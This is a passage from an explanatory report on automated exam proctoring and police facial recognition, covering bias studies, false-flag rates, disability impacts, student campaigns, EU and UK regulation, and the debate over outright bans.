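Lighting may account for part of the result. Students with darker skin more often had a lamp or window behind or beside them, which makes a face harder to detect. Skin tone was also graded from students' own webcam photographs, so poor lighting may have made some students look darker than they were and exaggerated the link between skin tone and flags. Such errors cannot explain the whole gap, because students who described themselves as Black also had more flags than those who described themselves as white, and the software flagged them for longer, an average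 of 2.8 minutes compared with 0.85.

The study covers one version of one product, now six years old. It is still good evidence that face detection can treat students unequally without identifying any of them.

### How many flagged students are innocent

A flag is weak evidence if most students are honest. Suppose 1,000 students take an exam and 40 of them cheat. That is about the rate at Louisville, where the researchers saw possible cheating in 12 of 298 recordings. Respondus Monitor had given only four of those 12 a medium or high priority for review. At that rate, it would pick out about 13 of the 40 students who cheated.

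The software gave 65 of 358 students (18 per cent) a medium or high priority, and most of those 65 must have been honest. If it also flags 18 per cent of the 960 honest students in the example, that adds 173 people, and the teacher has 186 students to review, 93 per cent of them honest.

The general formula uses three shares. Let c be the share of students who cheat, s the share of cheats whom the software flags, and f the share of honest students whom it flags. The innocent share of all flagged students is:

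f(1 − c) / [f(1 − c) + sc]

Even if the software flagged all 40 cheats, 81 per cent of flagged students would still be innocent. Flagging a tenth as many honest students would help more, cutting the figure to 56 per cent. The figure also depends on how common cheating is. If a fifth of the students cheated, 68 per cent of those flagged would be innocent.

These figures are rough because four recordings out of 12 is a tiny sample and the researchers could count only the cheating they could see. Some of the "innocent" students may have had a phone out of view. A priority rating also means only that someone should review the recording, not that the student cheated. But the reviewer has to be able to tell who cheated, and the Twente reviewers mostly could not. They also found whole recordings so boring that they skipped to the flagged moments.

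EFF reports that ExamSoft, the company behind Examplify, flagged more than a third of online test-takers in a 2020 bar exam. EFF pressed the examiners to give those flagged more time and information to defend themselves.

Nobody knows how many flags end in a penalty. In Louisville's records, Respondus Monitor was never the main evidence in a formally reported case and supported the accusation in only three. Yet instructors told Yoder-Himes and colleagues that they often rely on such software to identify cheating and rarely report the cheating to the college. A student in one of those informal cases might lose marks without a hearing.

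### Errors and security risks in exam software

A student who fails the identity check may be unable to start the exam. The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* describes Areeb Khan, a law student in New York who tried to take a practice bar exam on Examplify. The program reported that it could not identify his face because of poor lighting. He added lights and moved to the bathroom, the brightest room in his flat, before he suspected that his dark skin was the problem.

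Burgess and colleagues found that Examplify used a publicly available facial recognition model, and they tested it on four collections of photographs. On average, the model failed to match two pictures of the same person 11.47 per cent of the time. At that rate, about one honest student in nine would fail to be matched on the first attempt.

The average covers a wide range, from 0.66 per cent on government photographs to 22 per cent on one set of pictures from the internet. Webcam images probably fall somewhere between the two. The model also accepted about one impostor in five in the two collections with the most controlled photographs.

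The racial gap in the model's errors depended on which photographs were used. In one internet collection, the model failed to match 20 per cent of image pairs of Black people and 13 per cent of pairs of white people. On the government photographs, it did slightly better for Black people than for white people. This makes the bias hard to correct, because a vendor cannot know in advance what lighting and cameras students will have. Burgess and colleagues recommended that a person, rather than software, check students' identities.

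They also found that students could bypass the anti-cheating measures in all four programs. Exam software runs on a machine that the student controls, so someone with enough skill, or enough money to hire help, can usually get around it. Honest students still bear the burden of running it. Examplify, for example, installed a service with extensive access to the computer. The service kept running after the exam, recorded which applications were open, and sent that record to the company the next time the student opened the program.

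### Anxiety and disability

Students score lower on proctored exams. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) describes a study by Dendir and Maxwell of 648 students in two online courses. Average exam scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower with webcam proctoring than in earlier terms without it. A meta-analysis that Burgess and colleagues cite found a smaller gap of a fifth of a standard deviation, which would be a few points on most exams.

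Students may score lower on proctored exams because proctoring stops cheating, which is the obvious explanation, or because it makes them anxious. Woldeab and Brothen (2019), in *21st Century Assessment*, studied 631 students and found that those prone to test anxiety scored lower, especially in online proctored exams. *Watching you watching me* tried to separate the two explanations with 112 students in three online psychology courses. One section of each course took the first exam with proctoring and another took it without. The proctored students did worse even when the exam was open-book, and their anxiety explained part of the difference.

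Hidden notes are less useful in an open-book exam, so fear of detection should matter less. But students could still have asked a friend for help, and the study attributes only part of the fall in scores to anxiety. Proctoring probably lowers some scores by preventing cheating and others by upsetting honest students, and an average doesn't show which cause applies to which student.

Proctorio disputes that its cameras cause anxiety. *Proctoring decisions can't be made in a vacuum*, on the company's website, cites a review of 3,983 webcam-proctored exams. Students with high test anxiety showed signs of stress, but the review found no evidence that the webcam had caused it. As Proctorio describes it, the review covered only proctored exams, so it cannot show how the same students would have behaved without a camera.

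*Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed recent evidence on disability, from interviews with 16 American students who had official exam accommodations. One student used a screen magnifier and leaned towards the screen to read. Each movement produced a flag, and the proctor ended her exam when she reached the limit. She retook it under a more lenient proctor, who flagged her less often.

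Another student needed to change a wet incontinence pad, could not find a way to contact the proctor, and finished the exam sitting in it. Several tried to suppress movements caused by their disabilities, and seven said being watched had harmed their concentration. One of them got the video monitoring switched off with the help of the university's disability office.

Sixteen interviews cannot show how common such problems are, and the students' views differed. Most accepted some loss of privacy, or at least understood the need for it, because they wanted to prevent cheating. One liked that he could not see the proctor, while others found it disturbing to be watched by someone they could not see. Several resented being flagged for using an adjustment that their university had already approved.

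### The student petitions of 2020

The students who campaigned against automated proctoring in 2020 were already using the software, whereas Fight for the Future's campus petitions against facial recognition had mostly gone to universities that did not use it. By November 2020, more than 60,000 people across the United States had signed petitions against proctoring, according to EdSurge's *Pushback is growing against automated proctoring services but so is their use* (2020).

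*Students are pushing back against proctoring surveillance apps* (Zhang, 2020), written for EFF, lists many of the petitions. One against the program Honorlock had over 7,200 signatures at Florida International University, and another had over 6,300 at the University of Texas at Dallas. Students objected to strangers filming their bedrooms, and pointed out that not everyone had a quiet room or a webcam. Students at Washington State University cited a July 2020 breach that exposed the data of 440,000 users of another vendor, ProctorU.

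The clearest success was at the City University of New York (CUNY), where a petition backed by the student senate gathered 27,000 signatures. The university decided that staff could not compel students to take part in online proctoring, but it did not ban the software. The University of London moved away from the program Proctortrack after a petition there.

CUNY's decision is easier to credit to students than most of the pledges on the facial recognition scorecard, because it changed the university's practice.

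### Parents, publishers and the call for a complete ban

Meanwhile, proctoring was spreading beyond exams. EdSurge reported that Proctorio had made deals with McGraw-Hill and other textbook publishers to include its software in their online course materials, so students might be monitored while doing homework. In December 2020, more than 2,000 parents signed an open letter asking McGraw-Hill to end the partnership. Fight for the Future's *2000 Parents Call on McGraw-Hill Publishing to End Partnership with Proctorio* (2020) contains the full letter, which accuses the publisher of contradicting its own commitments to diversity.

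The parents also objected to how Proctorio treated its critics. Erik Johnson, a student at Miami University in Ohio, posted an analysis of the company's code. According to Fight for the Future, Proctorio's chief executive then sent him intimidating messages. Motherboard reported that a learning technology specialist at the University of British Columbia had used up his savings defending himself against a Proctorio lawsuit. Such cases also matter to the evidence, because outsiders did most of the testing described above.

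McGraw-Hill met the campaigners in January 2021. Fight for the Future's *20+ human rights organizations call on McGraw-Hill to end relationship* (2021) says the company admitted it had not consulted experts on privacy or racial justice before making the deal. McGraw-Hill agreed to consider whether the software fitted its values. A month later it had announced nothing, and the campaigners organised a day of protest on Twitter that produced at least 578 posts.

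On 16 June 2021 the group published *Ban Eproctoring* (2021), a scorecard of universities that uses campaigners' name for automated proctoring. It listed MIT, Princeton and the University of California, Berkeley, among those that had ended any contracts. Princeton said it did not proctor exams because students take them under an honour code, so its place on the list is little evidence of the campaign's influence. The University of Colorado at Boulder, Louisiana State University and the University of Maryland planned to continue using automated proctoring.

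The scorecard's website let visitors test whether Proctorio's face detection worked on them. Fight for the Future said that the underlying algorithms failed to detect Black faces 57 per cent of the time. The announcement gave no figure for white faces, so readers could not tell from it whether the software performed worse on Black faces.

Three weeks later, 19 organisations asked administrators to ban proctoring completely in universities and schools. Fight for the Future's *19 human rights, civil liberties, and youth advocacy organizations* lists the signatories, including Access Now, EPIC, the Center for Democracy & Technology and FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing. They argued that proctoring invades privacy, discriminates by race and disability, treats students as guilty until proven innocent and does not prevent cheating.

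The evidence for these claims is uneven. The Louisville study, published a year later, supported the charge of racial bias, and the Twente test supports the claim that the software misses cheaters. Neither study shows that proctoring fails to deter cheating. Most of the Twente volunteers thought it would deter cheating, and Bergmans and colleagues compared it to a placebo, which works to the extent that people believe in it.

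Another petition, *Stop Racist Proctoring in Schools!*, concerned younger pupils. Janice Wyatt-Ross, a special educator, describes how her daughter Amaya tried ten times to start a biology quiz and succeeded only after shining an LED torch in her face. Wyatt-Ross asked the US education secretary to advise state schools to stop using the software. The later student petition on facial recognition was also only a request for guidance.

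### Who stopped and who continued

Some institutions, including CUNY and London, gave up proctoring software under pressure. Yoder-Himes and colleagues cite a January 2021 report that the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign would stop using Proctorio after a student outcry. The University of Twente decided early in the pandemic, before its researchers ran their test, not to rely on online proctoring.

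Other universities kept automated proctoring. At Tilburg University, in the Netherlands, over 5,000 people signed a petition against Proctorio, and students and lecturers wrote critical open letters. The university introduced the software anyway, but only in a limited way, according to its news site, Univers. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences still describes Proctorio as its software for online exams. The practice outlasted the pandemic in the United States too. All of Kwapisz and colleagues' interviewees had taken a monitored exam within the previous two years, and one said that "everyone's doing online proctoring now".

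The campaign won at particular universities, but there is no sign that it ended automated proctoring. No one has published a count of how many institutions have dropped the software since 2021.

### What the law allows

European data protection law has not stopped proctoring. The University of Amsterdam's student council sued the university over Proctorio and lost on appeal in June 2021, according to Ad Valvas, which covers the neighbouring VU Amsterdam. That month, a security firm told Proctorio about a flaw that could have let criminals record students through their webcams and enter their email and payment accounts. The company fixed it within a week.

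Consent is as doubtful a legal basis for proctoring as it was for the Swedish roll call. Burgess and colleagues point out that a law student who refuses the software cannot qualify as a lawyer, and write that "Such a choice is not a choice." Kwapisz and colleagues cite legal scholars who think proctoring may breach the GDPR for this reason. But the GDPR offers other legal bases, so a university's system can be lawful even if students' consent is not valid.

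The EU's AI Act regulates exam monitoring without prohibiting it. Annex III, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, lists as high-risk any AI system intended for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests" at any level of education. That wording probably doesn't cover simple browser locks or people watching through a video link. The Act does ban emotion recognition in education, which would include software that inferred from a student's face that she was nervous.

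The testing that high-risk status requires could make a real difference, since Yoder-Himes and colleagues complained that vendors did not provide data on bias. The required human oversight may achieve less if the overseers get bored as easily as the Twente reviewers did.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The law was published on 24 July, just over a week before the deadline, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Rules for high-risk systems in education now start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. Only one had been published by October 2026, when the European Parliament last updated its briefing *AI Act* (2025).

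### The case for keeping proctoring

Online proctoring lets people take exams when they cannot easily travel to a hall, for example because they live far away, care for relatives or are ill. In another study, Woldeab and Brothen found that participants would choose an online proctored exam over one in a classroom, and thought that proctoring reduced cheating and made their results more credible to employers and graduate schools. Students who strongly dislike proctoring may avoid courses that use it, so the participants may view it more favourably than students in general.

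Honest students also lose when others cheat, especially where students are graded against each other or a degree leads to a licence. Bergmans and colleagues, whose results were damaging to Proctorio, insisted that a diploma becomes worthless without reliable testing. Some evidence suggests that online supervision can be adequate. *Online proctored assessment during COVID-19* examined grades in a Dutch economics programme and found no convincing sign that students cheated more under online proctoring than under supervision in person. However, the study looked for suspicious patterns in grades, so it would have missed cheating that left none.

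*Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (2023) surveyed 26 teachers who had used online proctoring. Just over half were not at all concerned about students having to install the software, but they hesitated to call it a reasonable trade-off between privacy and exam integrity.

Chatbots have strengthened the argument for supervision. A study by Chan and Ahn of about 2,000 students found a correlation of 0.59 between their scores on unsupervised online exams and their scores on supervised ones, which suggested that cheating was either rare or not very useful. But the online exams took place early in the pandemic, before chatbots could answer exam questions well.

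Checking the finished work is not a dependable substitute for proctoring. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites a test of 14 AI-text detectors, all less than 80 per cent accurate. In another test, detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 per cent of essays by non-native English writers. Some newer detectors do better and produce few false positives, according to *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*. Even so, a text gives less direct evidence of who wrote it than watching someone write it.

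This supports supervision more than it supports the current software. Students can use a chatbot on a phone in their lap, out of the webcam's view. Locking the laptop and tracking eye movements may deter undecided students from cheating, but determined students have better tools for it than they did in 2020.

### Alternatives to automated proctoring

Burgess and colleagues mainly advised setting work that leaves little to gain from cheating, such as projects and open-book essays with unrestricted access to sources. That was sensible in 2022, but an essay written at home is now among the easiest assignments to complete with a chatbot. Bergmans and colleagues also mention oral exams and giving students different versions of the questions. An oral exam is harder to delegate because the examiner can ask why an answer is right, but it takes far more staff time in a course of several hundred students.

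When a written exam has to be supervised, Burgess and colleagues would let students choose between using a computer provided by the institution and taking the exam on paper with a person in the room. With either option, students would not have to install monitoring software on their own computers. In-person supervision has never caught every cheater, but an invigilator can see under the desk and respond to a student who needs to leave the room.

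Students who cannot reach the campus would need a local test centre, which online courses used before automated proctoring became common. Test centres also have drawbacks. One blind student whom Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed did not know whether the cameras watching her were on the computer or on the walls. The researchers would rather improve the software than abolish it. They suggest telling students exactly what it records and involving disabled people in its design from the start.

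A university could also keep the recordings but stop using the scores to choose suspects. Yoder-Himes and colleagues suggest using proctoring to deter cheating and to check suspicions that arise in other ways. A teacher who noticed two identical wrong answers could then consult the video, but students would not have to explain themselves just because the software had lost track of their faces 20 times.

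## How regulated use works and what it has produced

London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3.5 million faces with live facial recognition in 2025 and made 1,010 arrests, according to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. A written policy limits whom officers may look for, where they may look and what data they may keep. Officers usually park a van with cameras at a place chosen in advance and put up signs. When the software reports a match, they decide whether to stop the person.

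### Who goes on the watchlist

Limits on the watchlist are meant to stop police from identifying every passer-by. Shorter lists also produce fewer false alerts. The Met draws up a new list for each deployment no more than 24 hours beforehand, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. This makes officers less likely to stop someone who is no longer wanted by the police or courts.

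Even a newly compiled watchlist depends on the accuracy of the records behind it. The Home Office plans to use live facial recognition to help enforce immigration rules as well as criminal law. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) reports a warning from Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which campaigns for EU citizens in Britain, that errors in official records could cause the system to flag people wrongly. Tests of the software's accuracy would not detect these errors, because the software would have matched the face correctly.

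A serious-crime limit, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, restricts searches to people suspected of serious offences, so that police don't scan a crowd to find someone who owes a fine. The watchlists of London's Metropolitan Police also include people wanted for lesser offences, since the force said an early total of 540 arrests covered offences "ranging from shoplifting to rape". In Croydon, south London, officers arrested a 36-year-old woman who had missed a court date over an assault in 2004, when she was in her early or mid-teens.

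If a law allows police to use facial recognition only for listed serious crimes, lawmakers can weaken that limit by adding offences to the list. A limit based on the maximum sentence can also cover minor cases. Theft carries up to seven years in prison in England, so a rule covering offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years would let police search a crowd for a bicycle thief.

### Who approves a deployment

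The Met's policy allows live facial recognition for three purposes, according to the High Court's judgment in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). Officers may use it at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and critical infrastructure, or where intelligence suggests a particular wanted person is likely to be. Senior officers authorise each deployment and must first consider whether it is proportionate, including whether it might deter people from a lawful protest.

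A warrant requirement would mean that a judge, rather than the police, approves each operation. It would work best when police are looking for one person, because a judge can assess the evidence that a murder suspect will pass through a certain station on Friday. A deployment at a crime hotspot may involve a very long list of names, and no judge could examine the case for each. Judges also depend on what police tell them. In the American cases of Robert Dillon and Kimberlee Williams, officers obtained arrest warrants by leaving out facts that would have cast doubt on the facial recognition match.

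### Thresholds, tests and the officer's decision

A minimum threshold is meant to keep weak matches from reaching an officer. The Met never sets its threshold below 0.6 and typically uses 0.64, according to Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*. A threshold rule has to name the software and its version as well as the number. It does nothing for people the cameras miss, and a force under pressure to make arrests has a reason to lower the threshold.

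Independent tests measure how the software performs at a given threshold. The Met relies on the National Physical Laboratory's finding that its software treats groups evenly at these settings, although the laboratory found a significant imbalance at a threshold of 0.56. Tests can also prompt a force to act. Essex Police had already paused their live cameras when the regulator's auditors arrived, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). But a laboratory cannot test where a force parks its vans or whom it puts on its watchlist, and both affect who gets stopped.

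Human review is the last check before officers stop someone. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition system falsely flagged ten people. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

Review did not prevent officers from wrongly stopping Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who volunteers with young people affected by violence. On 23 February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched him with a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers asked him to prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

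Brothers often look alike to people as well as to software, so an officer who compared the two pictures might well have thought they showed the same man. Thompson then had to prove that he was not the man police wanted. The Met truthfully says it has never arrested anyone because of a false alert from live facial recognition, but that record does not cover what happened to Thompson.

### What police keep and what they publish

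Deletion is meant to prevent police from building a record of where people go. When the Met's system finds no match, it immediately deletes the biometric data and blurs the person's image. Officers delete the watchlist after the deployment. Deletion is a strong safeguard against later misuse as long as nobody changes the settings, but it doesn't help people who stay away because of the cameras. Police also keep the photographs they used to make the watchlist in their databases and can use them in later watchlists.

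Public logs let outsiders check whether police keep to the rules. The Met announces the date, time and place of each deployment beforehand and publishes an annual report, but its figures still leave gaps. The three categories of arrest that Jacques lists add up to 981, while the total is 962, perhaps because some people belonged to two categories. Garbett (2026), a member of the London Assembly, complained in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that the Met had not disclosed the true cost of its deployments. She argued that without this figure, the force could not prove that the cameras did more for public safety than other policing would. She wants the Met to stop using the cameras immediately.

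A log is also of little use unless someone has the power to act on it. San Francisco's police recorded their forbidden requests for face searches, but the city did not penalise them.

### Why police and critics quote different numbers

The Met's most detailed annual figures cover September 2024 to September 2025. In 203 deployments, the cameras scanned more than three million faces and raised 2,077 alerts, ten of them false. Officers made 962 arrests. Each side can take an accurate figure from these totals:

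| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts per face scanned | 10 ÷ 3,000,000 | 0.0003%, or 1 in 300,000 |
| False alerts per alert | 10 ÷ 2,077 | 0.48%, or 1 in 208 |
| Alerts that did not lead to an arrest | 1,115 ÷ 2,077 | 54% |
| Arrests per face scanned | 962 ÷ 3,000,000 | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,100 |

The Met reports false alerts per face scanned, which is the right measure of a passer-by's risk of a mistaken stop. Officers deciding how far to trust an alert need the share of alerts that are false, which is 1,400 times higher. Since only one in 208 alerts is false, they can trust an alert a good deal, but not completely. Both rates are good, and better than the imaginary school described earlier might suggest, because wanted people pass the Met's cameras far more often than banned visitors enter a school.

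Big Brother Watch (2025) used the third measure when it complained that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. This is a criticism of the watchlist, not the software. Many of these people were probably under court orders or on the sex offenders' register, and police stopped them to check that they were obeying their conditions. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach. At the 2026 carnival, they stopped 86 and arrested seven, according to the Home Office. Police can count all 116 alerts as correct, although more than 100 of the stops led to no arrest for a breach.

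The rates for 2025 as a whole are similar. Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, gives 12 false alerts for that year in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. Ten times as many scans at the same settings would produce about 100 false alerts a year and about 11,000 alerts that lead to no arrest.

Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. The Met called this a very small sample and said the imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, at least eight of ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about one time in 18, and if 40 per cent were, about one time in 80. Black people make up far less than half of London's population,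 though their share may have been higher near the cameras. Ten cases are too few to settle the question, but they give the Met little reason to be confident that no imbalance exists.

Small numbers can also make a force's system look more accurate than it is. Sussex Police called their system "100 percent" accurate after 180,000 scans produced 61 alerts, none of them false, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. With that many scans, the true rate of false alerts could still be as high as one in 60,000, five times the Met's.

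### Thompson's challenge in the High Court

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court over its live facial recognition policy. They argued that the policy let officers use the technology across so much of London, and left them so much choice, that it did not meet the standard human rights law sets for a legal rule. Such a rule must be clear enough for people to foresee how police will apply it, and must protect them from arbitrary decisions. Thompson and Carlo did not argue that live facial recognition was unlawful in itself.

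The claimants who challenged the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy relied on *Bridges*, an earlier case in which the Court of Appeal criticised South Wales Police for having no clear criteria for watchlists or locations. The High Court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026. It found that the Met's policy had fixed those faults, because its limits on why and where police could use the technology, and whom they could look for, worked together.

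The policy lets police use "operational experience" to identify crime hotspots, which the claimants said allowed officers to follow their instincts. The judges read the phrase as the accumulated experience of the whole force, applied alongside crime data. They also rejected the argument that police could just choose busy streets, because quiet places can be crime hotspots and many busy places are not.

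The judgment leaves several questions open. The court reviewed a policy that dates from September 2024, seven months after officers stopped Thompson. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and they brought no claim under the equality duty that binds public bodies. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues point out that the judges considered only the legal issues put to them. A court could therefore still find a particular deployment excessive or discriminatory, even though the policy is lawful.

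Rowley called the ruling an "important victory for public safety". Carlo said she and Thompson planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*.

### The government's plans for a law

The Met wrote the court-approved policy and can change it. Other forces have their own practices. The government now wants Parliament to set the basic rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies, and a single oversight body to replace several existing ones.

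Police would have to test their systems independently for bias by age, sex and race, and follow a new legal code of practice. In extreme cases, the oversight body could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Shops and other businesses that use facial recognition against crime would have a separate code.

The announcement says police may use facial recognition only when they "believe wanted people could be present in an area". If the bill copied that wording, it would restrict police very little, because a wanted person could be present in almost any busy part of London. The Met's own policy is stricter where it requires intelligence that someone is likely to be at a particular place.

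William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plans but wants to know how the law will define necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether a technology is acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough money. When his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) was published on 17 November, he was still waiting for the government to put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

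Police are expanding their use of facial recognition without waiting for legislation. The government has spent £11 million to triple the number of vans with live facial recognition in England and Wales. In June, Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reported Metropolitan Police plans for cameras in the West End and Soho, which critics said were "rushing ahead" of regulation. By 20 November, 100 of the force's officers were trying out handheld facial recognition on the street, according to Big Brother Watch (2026). The force had earlier told the public that it did not use handheld facial recognition. Signs and advance notices offer less protection against handheld devices, because an officer can scan someone anywhere.

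### Detroit's rules for retrospective searches

Most of the Met's safeguards for live facial recognition make little sense when a detective is trying to identify a thief from a picture. There is no crowd to warn, and the search may cover millions of photographs instead of a short list. The main safeguard in these searches is to corroborate a match with other evidence.

Detroit accepted the best-known rules of this kind in June 2024, when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit over his wrongful arrest. Its police may not arrest someone based only on a facial recognition match, or only on a match followed by a photo line-up.

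Under those rules, the evidence against Dillon in Florida would not have been enough. The investigator would have had to look for other evidence, such as phone records or a sighting of Dillon's car, and would probably have found that he was hundreds of miles away.

Requiring corroboration can still fail if police accept weak evidence. An officer might cite as corroboration that the suspect lives nearby or has a similar earlier conviction, which is true of many innocent people. The rule also depends on police knowing that a search took place, and the bank that named Kimberlee Williams did not explain how it had identified her.

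The settlement's duty to warn prosecutors guards against some of this, and its audit of past cases could reveal mistakes that no one has challenged yet.

The ACLU's April 2026 list of wrongful arrests includes three in Detroit, all from before the settlement. That is encouraging, but the list came out less than two years after the settlement, and some wrongful arrests have taken longer than that to become public. Detroit's police may also be making fewer face searches, which would have reduced mistakes even if the new rules had changed nothing else.

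### What the arrests are worth

Some of the people police find with live facial recognition are dangerous. Police stopped Adenola Akindutire during a deployment in Stratford, east London, in April 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Arrest landmark for Met officers using live facial recognition*. He had attacked a man with a machete during a robbery, leaving the victim with life-changing injuries. More than a quarter of the Met's live facial recognition arrests in the year to September 2025 involved violence against women and girls, including suspected rape and strangulation. By then, more than 1,000 of the 1,400 people arrested since the Met began using the technology had been charged or cautioned.

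It is harder to know how many of them police would have found anyway. One man arrested at the 2025 carnival for harassing a woman had been wanted by the courts for almost ten years, and the woman arrested in Croydon had been at large for more than 20. Ordinary methods had failed in both cases, although police may not have tried very hard. Officers might have caught others within weeks by knocking on their doors.

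Finding missing people is one of the policy's stated purposes. When the Met announced its annual results, it gave the number of arrests, which are easier to present as a success, but not the number of missing people it found.

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met used live facial recognition cameras mounted on lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of Croydon's high street. The cameras scanned more than 470,000 people in 24 operations, which led to 173 arrests and one false alert. The Met reports that crime in the area was 10.5 per cent lower than in the same months a year earlier, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21 per cent.

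The arrests are good evidence that the cameras found wanted people. The fall in crime is weak evidence that they prevented offences:

- The Met's announcement compares Croydon only with its own past. Crime might have fallen by as much in a similar area without cameras.
- The Met chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot. Places chosen after a bad year often improve the next year whatever police do.
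- Each operation brought specialist and neighbourhood officers onto the high street, and their presence may have deterred offenders.
- At one arrest every 35 minutes, the cameras ran for only about 100 hours in six months, or around 2 per cent of the time.

The cameras could still have reduced crime outside those hours, because someone in custody can't offend in public. A better test would be to send the same number of officers to each of a few dozen similar hotspots and put cameras in half of them, picked at random. If crime fell further where there were cameras, the officers could not explain the difference. Police would also have to check whether offenders had moved a few streets away. The same problems affect the Met's larger claim that facial recognition contributed to a fall in London's murder rate, since murders are rare and rise and fall for many reasons.

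Results elsewhere suggest that the cameras work better in some places than in others. British Transport Police spent £320,000 on a trial at London stations that scanned more than 500,000 faces, according to Liang. It produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. At the Met's rate, that many scans would have led to about 160 arrests. The software is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The rail police may have had a shorter watchlist, or one with fewer people who used those stations. The Met's results are therefore a poor guide for a force deciding whether to buy cameras, unless that force has a similar watchlist and similar streets.

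### The case for rules

People who favour regulation cite arrests like Akindutire's, which a ban would have made less likely. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, compares live facial recognition to fingerprints and DNA, which police also learned to use under legal controls. He thinks it will help police catch many more criminals if an officer makes the final decision and an independent body oversees the police. Al Murray, the director of PoliceAI, argues that safeguards and public accountability help forces adopt the technology consistently and with public confidence.

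The industry wants rules too. Sue Daley of techUK says its members support "clear, consistent regulation" because public support depends on it. Companies that sell facial recognition have an interest in a law that permits it, but they are probably right that a scandal under vague rules would hurt them more than strict rules would. The Security Industry Association points to suppliers whose algorithms show no detectable bias. If only some products are biased, a law can require police to buy better ones.

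Webster's support carries more weight because he does not play down the harm. Webster, who is a professor as well as a regulator, calls live facial recognition intrusive and says it conflicts directly with rights to privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly. He still thinks legislation could allow proportionate use. He has watched several police forces deploy the technology and seen that their practices differ, which a national standard could correct. He also expects facial recognition to spread to drones and officers' body cameras, and wants Parliament to be able to bring new technologies under the same law.

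Supporters can also cite public opinion. Surveys for the London mayor's policing office found that four in five Londoners supported the use of live facial recognition. The Met prefers to quote 85 per cent, the share who support particular uses such as finding serious and violent criminals. People who support those uses may not support scanning a crowd for shoplifters or for people who have broken immigration rules.

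All of these arguments assume that police will follow the rules, and the record so far is mixed. The ICO audited five forces that use facial recognition, all of them already subject to data protection law, and made 107 recommendations on matters such as senior oversight, data retention and bias checks. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, some recommendations concerned compliance and others good practice, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part. In August 2026 the ICO was urging police to put them into effect, Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*.

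## The arguments for an outright ban and the replies

Two American professors, the philosopher Evan Selinger and the lawyer Woodrow Hartzog, make the fullest academic case for a ban. Both signed Access Now's open letter. They want a wide-ranging ban but would welcome narrower ones, including in schools, as a start.

The London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent body, opposed an outright ban in 2019. It saw "important ethical issues" in live facial recognition but did not think they necessarily made it too dangerous to use. Biometric Update's *Ethics panel sets criteria for London police use of live facial recognition* reports that the panel would allow it if police could prove that it would not bring racial or gender bias into their work. Much of the disagreement is about whether identifying people is harmful even when it is accurate.

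### Anonymity and protest

One argument for a ban would apply even to a system that never made a mistake:

1. People in public are usually anonymous to strangers, and they rely on this when they go to a protest or a clinic.
2. Facial recognition lets whoever runs the cameras identify everyone who passes, cheaply and from a distance.
3. People who expect cameras to identify them avoid some lawful activities.
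4. Accurate identification is therefore harmful, and better software makes the harm worse.

Hartzog considers facial recognition different from other ways of tracking people. In Stanford CIS's *We Built an 'Unbelievable' (but Legal) Facial Recognition Machine*, he points out that faces are hard to hide and that governments already hold databases of names and faces, such as driving licence records. Even a mask may not help. According to Tech Policy Press, some companies now sell software designed to identify masked protesters.

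Defenders of regulation can reply that a camera doesn't have to end anyone's anonymity, since a system like the Metropolitan Police's deletes the biometric data of people who don't match the watchlist. But people decide whether to join a march based on what they believe the cameras do, and they have no way to check.

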